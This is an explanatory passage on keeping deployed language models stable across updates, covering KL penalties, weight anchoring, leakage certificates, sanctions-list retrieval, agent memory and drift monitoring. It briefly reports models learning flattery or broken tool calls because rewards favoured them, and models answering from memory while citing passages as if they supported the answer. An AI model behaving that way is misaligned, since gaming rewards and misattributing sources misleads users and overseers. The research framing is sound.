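where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the trusted version, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The updated model writes an answer, and the software looks up the probability that the updated and reference models each give to every token. It subtracts $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability (updated minus reference) from the reward. A token with probability 0.5 in the updated model and 0.1 in the reference lowers the reward by $\beta\ln 5$, or about $1.6\beta$. Tokens that have become less likely raise the reward slightly. The average log-probability difference over many answers estimates the KL divergence.

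*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how far such a penalty lets a model move. Suppose one kind of answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If the reference gives the rewarded answer with probability $q$, the best model under the penalty gives it with probability $Z$, where

$$\frac{Z}{1-Z} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

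The penalty limits how much training can multiply the odds. The table applies the formula to two starting points.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Reference gives the rewarded answer 80% of the time | Reference gives it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Whether the result in the last column is good depends on what the 1% answer is. If it is the correct way to handle conflicting documents, a strong penalty preserves the old model's mistake almost completely. If it is flattery that users reward with a thumbs-up, the same penalty keeps the model from learning to flatter. The formula doesn't account for which answer is right, so no value of $\beta$ suits both cases.

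A verifier can separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the same paper proposes a penalty, called CoKL, that applies only to how the model divides probability among the correct ones. The model can then shift probability freely from wrong answers to right ones while keeping the various correct approaches it already had. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. On their scale, 100 means the model kept all its mathematical ability and 0 means it lost as much as it did with no penalty. CoKL scored 72, 75 and 46, from the smallest model to the largest.

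An ordinary forward KL penalty did nearly as well, at 71, 73 and 45, though the models learned somewhat less about chat. The reverse KL penalty did much worse on the two larger models, and the largest retained less of its mathematical ability than it did with no penalty. In this experiment, the direction of the penalty mattered more than the refinement. CoKL also loses the main advantage of anchoring to a model, because it requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

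A weak penalty may achieve very little. Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning and counted how many of 112 measures of behaviour clearly changed. Without the penalty, 32 changed, compared with 33 at a strength of 0.05 and 13 at a strength of 0.5.

Some researchers prefer a more flexible constraint. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the reference model makes small corrections to the new model's outputs, and the constraint tightens only when those outputs get worse. Rewards rose substantially on dialogue and programming tasks. But the models also moved a long way from the reference, which is a poor result for an operator who wants to keep the behaviour testers approved.

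### Anchoring the weights

An older approach holds the weights in place instead of the answers. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which they compare to attaching a spring to each weight. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Training on a new task B minimises

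$$E_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[F_1(w_1-a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2-a_2)^2 + \dots\Big].$$

Here $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after the old task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The stiffness $F_i$ comes from Fisher information, which measures roughly how sharply the old task's error rises when weight $i$ moves. The developer calculates $F_i$ once, when task A ends, and then no longer needs the old examples.

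The two-weight model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows when this works. Suppose both weights are 1, and the old task is to answer 1 for the input $(0,1)$. Only $w_2$ affects that answer, so $F_1 = 0$ and $F_2 = 1$. In a new example, the correct answer for $(1,1)$ is 4. Ordinary training raises both weights to 2, which changes the old answer from 1 to 2. With the springs, $w_1$ rises to 3, $w_2$ stays at 1, and both answers are right.

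The method works less well when the old task depends on a combination of weights. In the earlier example of forgetting, the old task was to output 2 for $(1,1)$, and the new one was to output 3 for $(1,0)$. The old input makes both springs equally stiff, so with $\lambda = 1$, training stops at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, which gets both answers wrong by 1. The weights 3 and $-1$ would satisfy both tasks, but the method scores each weight separately and doesn't account for how the two could move in opposite directions without changing the old answer.

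Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected those tasks but kept the network from learning the next one properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network retained the earlier tasks and learned new ones. They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, its total score stayed below the equivalent of one game at human level, while with elastic weight consolidation it learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

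These networks are small by current standards, and later work suggests that distance between weights poorly predicts what a model has forgotten.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared many measures of how much a model changes to see which best predicted forgetting. They first compared two training methods, supervised fine-tuning on outside examples and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. They used each method to teach a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning had damaged them. The reinforcement learning used no explicit KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain the result.

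Their explanation is that a model learning from its own answers tends to find a solution close to where it started. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. If it learns only from its own correct answers, it moves towards 75% A and 25% B, a reverse KL of 0.22 from the original. Training on outside examples that happen to use only B would instead move it towards 100% B, a reverse KL of 1.61. Both models would answer every such question correctly, but the second would have changed much more.

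To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network trained to recognise digits and items of clothing. They retrained it to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

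A further experiment gives stronger evidence that forgetting depends on how far the training answers lie from the model's own, regardless of training method. The researchers worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same advantage in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. But KL from the original model did not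 always predict forgetting in their experiments, so Shenfeld and colleagues' rule is less general than one would expect from the 96% figure.

The answers also have to be recent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented severe forgetting, while a single batch from the starting model did not. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to replay and reports 42–46% less forgetting than with ordinary replay.

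These results differ from model collapse, in which training a model on its own output ruins it, because they relied on an outside check. A program rewarded only answers that matched the correct result, whereas the collapse experiments had no check or a weak one, such as whether code compiled. Training a model on its own answers limits how far it moves, but the reward determines the direction. Cursor's Composer also trained almost entirely on its own recent work, yet it learned to issue broken tool calls because the reward favoured them.

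### Declaring in advance what an update may change

Staying close overall is not always enough. If the benefits office updates its assistant for new housing rules, it wants decisions on housing claims to change and decisions on disability claims to stay the same. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, offer a way to test for this:

1. Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update may affect. Usama and Qadir call this region a declared change envelope.
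2. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.
3. After training, the operator runs the incumbent $f_0$ and the candidate $f_1$ on the same unlabelled traffic.
4. The operator sets aside the inputs inside the region $E$ and counts how often the two models disagree on the rest.

The result of the count is an estimate of the leakage:

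$$\lambda = \Pr\big[f_1(x) \neq f_0(x)\;\big|\;x \notin E\big].$$

The developer has to choose the region before seeing what changed, or they could draw it around whatever did. The region also has to be reasonably small, because one that covered all traffic would guarantee zero leakage however the model changed. Legal schemes that approve changes in advance will need this kind of evidence.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that an input on which two models agree can't make one more accurate than the other. If they rarely disagree on unlabelled traffic, the operator can certify without any labels that the candidate is not much worse. Otherwise, people need to label only the disagreements. This is an efficient way to check for a loss of accuracy, but a useful update is supposed to cause disagreement. One of Usama and Qadir's updates would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even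 if it had leaked nothing, so testing all traffic together doesn't show whether an update leaked.

The problem may not show up in overall accuracy either. After a medical update, a Qwen model's accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of its answers to those questions had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong.

### How far updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested six models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas, including medicine, law and news. The four main updates were medical training, legal training, a new office rule that files science and technology news under Business, and a set of 400 altered facts. Their update methods included full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, direct editing of facts, and LoRA, which trains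 a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

With LoRA, the medical, legal and news updates mostly changed decisions outside the declared region. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside it. Part of this spread came from the news questions, which always listed science as option D and business as option C, so the models partly learned to choose C over D on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options cut the news update's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. That was still far above the 0.7–0.9% of decisions that changed through rounding errors when the researchers ran the same model twice with the questions grouped differently.

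Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the region, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, so this is a different quantity. The link is also partly mathematical. If $g$ is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its two likeliest answers, its decision can change only if

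$$\mathrm{KL}(f_0\,\|\,f_1) \ge \frac{g^2}{2}.$$

The incumbent refers the claim with probability 0.9, so the gap between the two options is 0.8, and changing the decision requires a KL of at least 0.32. The candidate's KL of 0.226 was too small. If the incumbent is split 52 to 48, a KL of 0.0008 can be enough. Close decisions therefore tend to change first, and those may be the ones where claimants most need consistency.

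### Distilling the incumbent's decisions

Most standard remedies for leakage failed because they didn't constrain the model on the right inputs. Training less and mixing in examples of the incumbent's decisions both helped, but not enough. A KL penalty on ordinary chat text made little difference. A strong penalty on the training questions reduced leakage mainly by preventing the update, so the news rule hardly took effect. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it applies to the questions where the model is supposed to change.

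Usama and Qadir instead distilled the incumbent, which means training the new model to reproduce the old one's answer probabilities. The training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{update}} + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x_j)\,\|\,p_1(x_j)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{update}}$ is the error on the update's own examples, $x_1$ to $x_m$ are unlabelled inputs, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the answer probabilities of the incumbent and the new model. At each step, the software takes one batch of training examples for the update and another of ordinary past claims. It runs the frozen incumbent on the past claims, measures how far the new model's probabilities differ, and adjusts the weights to reduce both the task error and that distance.

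The method is not new, but it worked much better than the alternatives. The table shows results for LoRA updates with $\beta = 1$. The intended effect is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, except for the news rule, where it is the increase in the share of science and technology articles filed under Business.

| Model and update | Leakage without anchoring | Leakage with anchoring | Intended effect without anchoring | Intended effect with anchoring |
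|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

A stronger anchor, with $\beta = 10$, reduced leakage from the Llama medical update to 2.5%. The unlabelled inputs needed the same format but didn't have to come from the same traffic. Multiple-choice questions from other collections worked almost as well.

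Anchoring also worked for reinforcement learning and for Qwen models of every size tested. Full fine-tuning needed very small training steps, because with larger steps the model never got close to the incumbent, no matter how heavily the loss weighted the anchor. On Mistral-7B, leakage fell but mostly stayed too high to pass the test.

### How many cases a certificate needs

Suppose the benefits office will accept leakage of up to 5% and wants at most a 5% chance of approving an update that leaks more. How many claims outside the declared region must it check, finding no changed decisions, before it approves an update?

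If the office plans a single test of fixed size, it needs $n$ large enough that an update with 5% leakage would rarely show no changes:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05.$$

The smallest such number is 59. The guarantee holds only if the office checks exactly 59 claims and rejects the update if even one decision has changed. A separate test of 93 claims would allow one change, but if the office continues to 93 after finding a change in the first 59, an update with 5% leakage has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. More frequent checks make this worse. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir with a tolerance of 2%, repeated use of a standard test approved 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

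They therefore use tests that stay valid no matter how often the operator checks the results. Each test keeps a running score, starting at 1, that measures how much better other leakage rates explain the results than a rate of 5% does. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check the score after every claim and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

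Their main version spreads its starting score evenly over every possible leakage rate from 0 to 100%. After $n$ claims with no changes, the score against 5% leakage is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\,0.95^{n}},$$

which first reaches 20 at $n = 158$. Most of the extra cost comes from covering every possible rate, not from the freedom to stop. In return, the office gets an upper limit on leakage that it can read against any tolerance, and with 451 unchanged claims it could certify 2%.

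If the office fixes the 5% tolerance in advance, it can use a narrower test that puts half of the starting score on zero leakage. Each unchanged claim divides that half by 0.95, so that half reaches 20 by the 72nd claim if none has changed.

| Test | May stop at any time | Tolerance fixed in advance | Claims needed if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single planned test | No | Yes | 59 |
| Narrower running test | Yes | Yes | 72 at most |
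| Main running test | Yes | No | 158 |

Real updates cause a few unintended changes, so they need more test cases. The anchored medical, legal and news updates on Qwen and Llama met the requirements for 5% certificates after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions, under an error limit tightened to account for testing four candidates each time. No LoRA update without anchoring met them. When Usama and Qadir retrained the anchored models and tested them on held-out questions, all six combinations of model and update passed again.

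### Four updates in a row

A system that keeps learning will go through many updates, and small unintended changes can add up. Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal, news and fact updates one on top of another, then compared the final model with the original on questions outside all four regions. Anchoring reduced the share of changed decisions from 19.0% to 4.3% for Qwen and from 41.1% to 5.8% for Llama, but the final update also changed fewer of the intended facts.

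The certificates for separate updates can also be combined, because the total change outside all the declared regions can't exceed the sum of the individual leaks. This sum gave upper limits of 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. But it grows with each update, and after 20 updates certified at 5% each it reaches 100% and no longer limits the change. A system updated every five hours would reach that point in about four days. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave much tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%, so an operator should keep the original version available.

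The operator also needs fresh traffic for each test if the results decide which model it releases. Otherwise the next model depends on the test cases, much as developers can overfit a test set by reusing it.

### What the certificates leave out

Anchoring can reduce the intended improvement. The table shows no loss for the Qwen medical update, but on a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 percentage points without anchoring and only 1.5 to 2.2 with it. Llama lost none of its improvement. Anchoring barely weakened the news rule, so the loss may matter most when an update brings only a small benefit.

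The certificates also cover only decisions, such as a choice from a list. In open-ended chat, regrouping the requests changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another model. Both rates exceed 10%, so no update could receive even a 10% certificate. An office could certify its assistant's decisions about whether to refer a claim, but not the letters it writes to claimants.

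A low average can hide a serious local change. One anchored update that altered facts had only 5.3% leakage on Qwen, yet it changed 89% of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. The office should therefore test important groups of claims separately. Usama and Qadir also used benchmark questions rather than live traffic, where the mix of questions changes over time.

Leakage counts beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. The medical update made Qwen slightly more accurate on other subjects and scored worse for it. Anchoring would tend to remove such gains. If a housing update happened to correct the assistant's handling of disability claims, the test would count every correction as a leak. To keep the improvement, the office would have to declare disability claims as part of a new update and use labelled cases to show that the new decisions were better.

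## Looking up verified facts instead of learning them

Anchoring keeps a model's decisions steady, but some of its facts need updating every few days. Training each new fact into the weights is slow and can disturb neighbouring facts, as one of Usama and Qadir's updates did even with anchoring. The system can instead look up fast-changing facts in an outside source that people maintain whenever it answers, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The weights still supply abilities that change slowly, such as understanding a question and writing a clear reply.

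### One question and one official list

*The UK Sanctions List*, which the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office has published since 2020, names people, organisations and ships subject to measures such as asset freezes. Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's AI assistant whether the bank can pay Halden Marine, a made-up shipping company.

Government officials decide who is on the list, and FCDO publishes it at web addresses that stay the same after each update. According to FCDO's *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List*, the fields for each entry include a unique ID, the date of designation, the date of the last change, spelling variations and aliases, the sanctions imposed and the reasons for them. Before anyone asks the assistant a question, the bank's software downloads the file, labels its copy with the version date and stores each entry as a separate passage. The assistant can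 read this copy but can't edit it.

When the question arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. Search software compares "Halden Marine" with every name and alias, and picks the closest entries.
2. The model receives the question and those entries, with an instruction to use nothing else. It replies that the company is subject to an asset freeze, and gives the entry's ID and the version date.
3. An ordinary program confirms that the ID exists and that the name and sanctions in the reply match the entry.
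4. If no entry supports an answer, the assistant reports that it found no match in that version of the list, and doesn't guess from memory. Doubtful matches go to a compliance officer.

The search is hard because one name can have many spellings. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared language models with the usual software for inexact matching. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and raised detection rates by 11%. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a safeguard for a related task, merging entries from different watchlists. One model judges whether two entries refer to the same person or company, a second looks for reasons to doubt that judgement, and a human reviews any disagreement.

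The UK Sanctions List doesn't cover every restriction. The UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026* mentions a separate list of 11 entities that face Russia-related financial and investment restrictions. An assistant that searched only the UK Sanctions List would miss these restrictions, so its reply has to say which list it searched.

### When an entry changes overnight

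The FCDO logged about 70 updates between 28 January and 12 October 2026, roughly one every four days. One update added 297 names under the Russia rules, and others removed names or corrected details.

Suppose the government adds Halden Marine to the list on a Monday evening. A model that relies on what it learned in the summer will clear the payment on Tuesday and keep doing so until somebody retrains it. If the government later removes the company, the retrained model may go on blocking it. With lookup, the bank's software fetches the new file overnight, and Tuesday's answer changes without any change to the model's weights. The bank can also undo a faulty download by restoring the previous file, and an auditor can see which version each answer relied on. But the answers are only as current as the bank's copy. A bank that downloaded the list once a week would typically be two updates behind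 by the end of the week.

### How well answers match their sources

The closest test of this arrangement comes from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of four US clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. Each model had to support every claim with an exact quote. A program checked whether the quotes were genuine, and another model judged whether they supported the whole claim. The researchers then searched the sections each model had read for better quotes. The table shows results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims.

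| Model | Has an exact quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of Claude Opus 5's claims that appeared unsupported did have support in the text it had read, but its quotes left out part of that support. A second search is therefore an easy improvement for the stronger models. The two smallest models gained less because many of their claims had no exact quote.

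Systems that search the open web have the additional problem that nobody has vetted their sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions to ten models and checked 761,495 citations against the pages they pointed to. They judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page (12.3% to 44.9%, depending on the model) and that 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5, for example, chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. A curated collection largely removes the problem of unsuitable sources. It also rules out invented web addresses, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, because the system can only retrieve documents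 that exist.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results by submitting 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

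A working link is little evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages could fail to support the specific claims nearly half the time.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the figures depend on automatic judges. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human researchers agreed with a model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and the model was usually more lenient. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was stricter than human coders, and in 16 of their 19 disagreements it missed support that the coders had found.

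### Stale copies and wrong passages

The UK list also provides a real example of a stale source. Until 28 January 2026, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) kept a separate list of people and organisations under financial sanctions. OFSI's old search page is still online, with a notice that it covers only designations up to that date. An assistant connected to it would find none of the 297 names in the later Russia update. In *UK sanctions screening update* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority told law firms to replace their links to the old list.

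The change could also cause problems for a bank that had switched to the right file. New entries no longer receive an OFSI Group ID, so software that still indexes entries by that number could drop every new name.

Email alerts from the government help, and the system can refuse to answer when its copy is too old. It should check when the source last changed as well as when the copy was downloaded, because downloading a discontinued list every night produces a new file with old contents. If a list that normally changes every four days goes a month without changes, someone should investigate.

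A current source doesn't help if the search returns the wrong passage. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that 94.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's statements were factual when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Part of the gap may exist because the questions that led to irrelevant citations were harder. GPT-4o may also have answered correctly from memory, which would not work for a fact that changed last night. A sanctions search can reduce such errors by comparing a second detail, such as a date of birth, and by refusing to answer when no entry is close enough.

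### When the source contradicts the model's memory

When a source changes overnight, it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) created such conflicts deliberately. They took questions that a model had answered correctly when given retrieved passages, replaced a value such as a year with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, it was answering from memory.

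The test covered only answers whose value also appeared in the passages. Among Qwen2.5 models, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters, and it was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a different method that put the share of citations added after the fact as high as 57%, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

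In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore did not show which source a model had used. Abbas and colleagues then tried a standard verification model, which judges whether a passage supports a claim. It distinguished the two kinds of answer no better than chance, even when it was given only the cited passage.

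Exact comparison is more promising for facts such as dates, amounts and ID numbers. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory, the passage it cited contained the stated value in none of the 35 answers. A simple text search would have caught all 35. When the model drew its answers from the passages and cited one, the cited passage contained the value 96.5% of the time. A text search wouldn't work for claims in the model's own words, and these tests used fairly small models.

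In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the value in the passage but objected that the source seemed wrong. That is useful if the source contains a mistake, but the model can raise the same objection when a value has genuinely changed overnight. A person should check such objections against the official source.

### When the index no longer matches the retrieval model

Many systems search by meaning instead of exact words. A retrieval model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the embeddings in an index. The system then embeds each question the same way and returns the documents with the closest embeddings. If developers update the retrieval model but keep the old index, the question embeddings are no longer comparable with the document embeddings.

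For example, suppose the index stores one document at $(1,0)$ and another at $(0,1)$. The old model maps a question to $(0.8,0.2)$, closer to the first document, which is the correct result. The updated model maps the same question to $(0.3,0.7)$, so the search returns the second document, although neither document has changed.

The obvious remedy is to re-index every document with the new model. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, propose correcting the questions instead. They run $N$ sample questions through both models and calculate the average shift:

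$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_{\text{new}}(q_i)-f_{\text{old}}(q_i)\big).$$

The system subtracts the shift $\Delta$ from the numbers for each new question before it searches the old index. In the example, the shift is $(-0.5,0.5)$, and subtracting it returns the question's numbers to $(0.8,0.2)$. After several updates, the system subtracts the sum of the shifts.

Goswami and colleagues trained a retrieval model on five collections in turn and then tested it on all five. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

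| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Updated model with old index | 49.4 |
| Updated model with all documents re-indexed | 50.1 |
| Old index with corrected questions | 53.5 |
| Old index with corrected questions, plus distillation during training | 54.1 |
| One model trained on all five collections together | 54.1 |

Re-indexing barely helped because the updated model had become worse at representing the older collections. The numbers it used to represent documents had also changed more than those it used for questions. The correction keeps the old index, which is better, but it works only if the system can identify which collection each question is about.

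Re-indexing a sanctions list takes little computation compared with re-indexing the 8.8 million passages in the largest of these collections, but it can still make the search worse. Before switching, the bank should test the new model and index on names whose correct entries it knows. It should also keep the old model and its index together in case it has to switch back.

### Memory the system writes for itself

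Some systems also look things up in notes they wrote themselves. This adds a feedback loop that a read-only source doesn't have, even if the weights never change.

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly decides that a customer is not the person on the list and saves that conclusion in a note. The next time the customer makes a payment, the assistant finds the note, clears the payment and saves a second note. The file now appears to contain two independent checks, and deleting the first note would still leave the second.

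Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to copy their earlier output, including its mistakes, when a new task resembles an old one. They tested four rules for saving past work with three agents, one each for answering questions about health records, planning driving routes and identifying network attacks. The strictest rule saved only results that matched the known correct answer, a check that stood in for human review. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

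| Agent | Save nothing new | Save everything | Save what a model approves | Save only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, though the difference was slight for network attacks. All three did best when what they saved was checked against correct answers. Having a model approve what was saved helped greatly with health records but left the driving agent worse off than it was with its original memory, so a weak verifier can do harm here just as it can in training.

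Errors in an agent's memory do less damage when the agent has other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. This is a good reason to check a remembered fact against the official source each time it is used.

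Deleting a bad entry may not be enough, because an agent may recreate it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that save general rules drawn from experience. A mistaken rule influences what an agent does, the agent saves a record of those actions, and it may later draw the same rule from that record. The evidence for this cycle is a statistical association, which doesn't prove that one rule caused the next.

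Their remedy is to keep the records of what happened but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In all four comparisons, this did better than saving the guidance. The largest gain was on simulated household tasks with Llama 4 Scout, where success rose from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest was 3.3 points. Old records can still carry a mistake forward, so the method weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it. For the bank, it is safer to save the customer's details and the ID of the list entry, and make a new comparison for each payment.

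### What lookup doesn't hold in place

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's factual knowledge from its propensities, or tendencies, such as when it refuses and how honest it is. Lookup can correct the facts without affecting the propensities. Like the benefits office's assistant, a bank assistant that learns from users' ratings could become too ready to dismiss a doubtful match. It might also start suggesting ways around a blocked payment, while still quoting every entry accurately.

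Choosing which facts belong in an answer also takes judgement, because a reply can match its source word for word and still omit a symptom that should send a patient to hospital. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers the necessary steps and warning signs.

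If the model controls when to search, its search behaviour can also drift. Ordinary software can force a search for every question, but the model still interprets the results. Keeping its interpretation consistent requires testing the system's behaviour as well as using a reliable source.

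## Measuring drift against reference data

Administrators can look for drift in a system's inputs, its outputs, its accuracy on a fixed reference set and its accuracy on recently verified cases. Tracking inputs and outputs takes little effort because it doesn't require correct answers, but measuring accuracy requires reference data. The table shows how each measurement would respond to four hypothetical changes.

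| What happened | Inputs | Outputs | Accuracy on fixed set | Accuracy on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More children visit a clinic whose flu model is worse on children | Change | Usually change | Same | Falls |
| Flu becomes rarer among patients with the same symptoms | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| The benefits assistant learns to refer fewer claims | Same | Change | Falls | Falls |
| The benefits office gets more claims of a type the assistant handles as well as any other | Change | May change | Same | Same |

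Only accuracy on fresh cases falls in all three harmful situations and stays the same in the harmless one. It is also the slowest and most expensive to measure, so most programmes rely heavily on the other measures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that teams use changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for performance because correct answers are often unavailable in live use.

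### Inputs and outputs

A drift statistic for inputs compares the current mix of cases with the mix at release. One such statistic, the KL divergence, is zero when the mix is unchanged. If the share of children among a clinic's patients rises from 10% to 50%, the KL divergence of the new mix from the old is $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$.

With enough data, almost any change is statistically significant. If the clinic's owner compares two periods of 100,000 visits each, a rise in the share of children from 10% to 10.5% is 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. But it lowers the flu model's accuracy by only about an eighth of a percentage point. Leest and colleagues write that teams set thresholds without knowing what is normal for the service, so the tests raise too many alarms and cause alert fatigue.

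The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digits within the image looks milder to a person than blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them, but of the three, only moving them consistently reduced accuracy.

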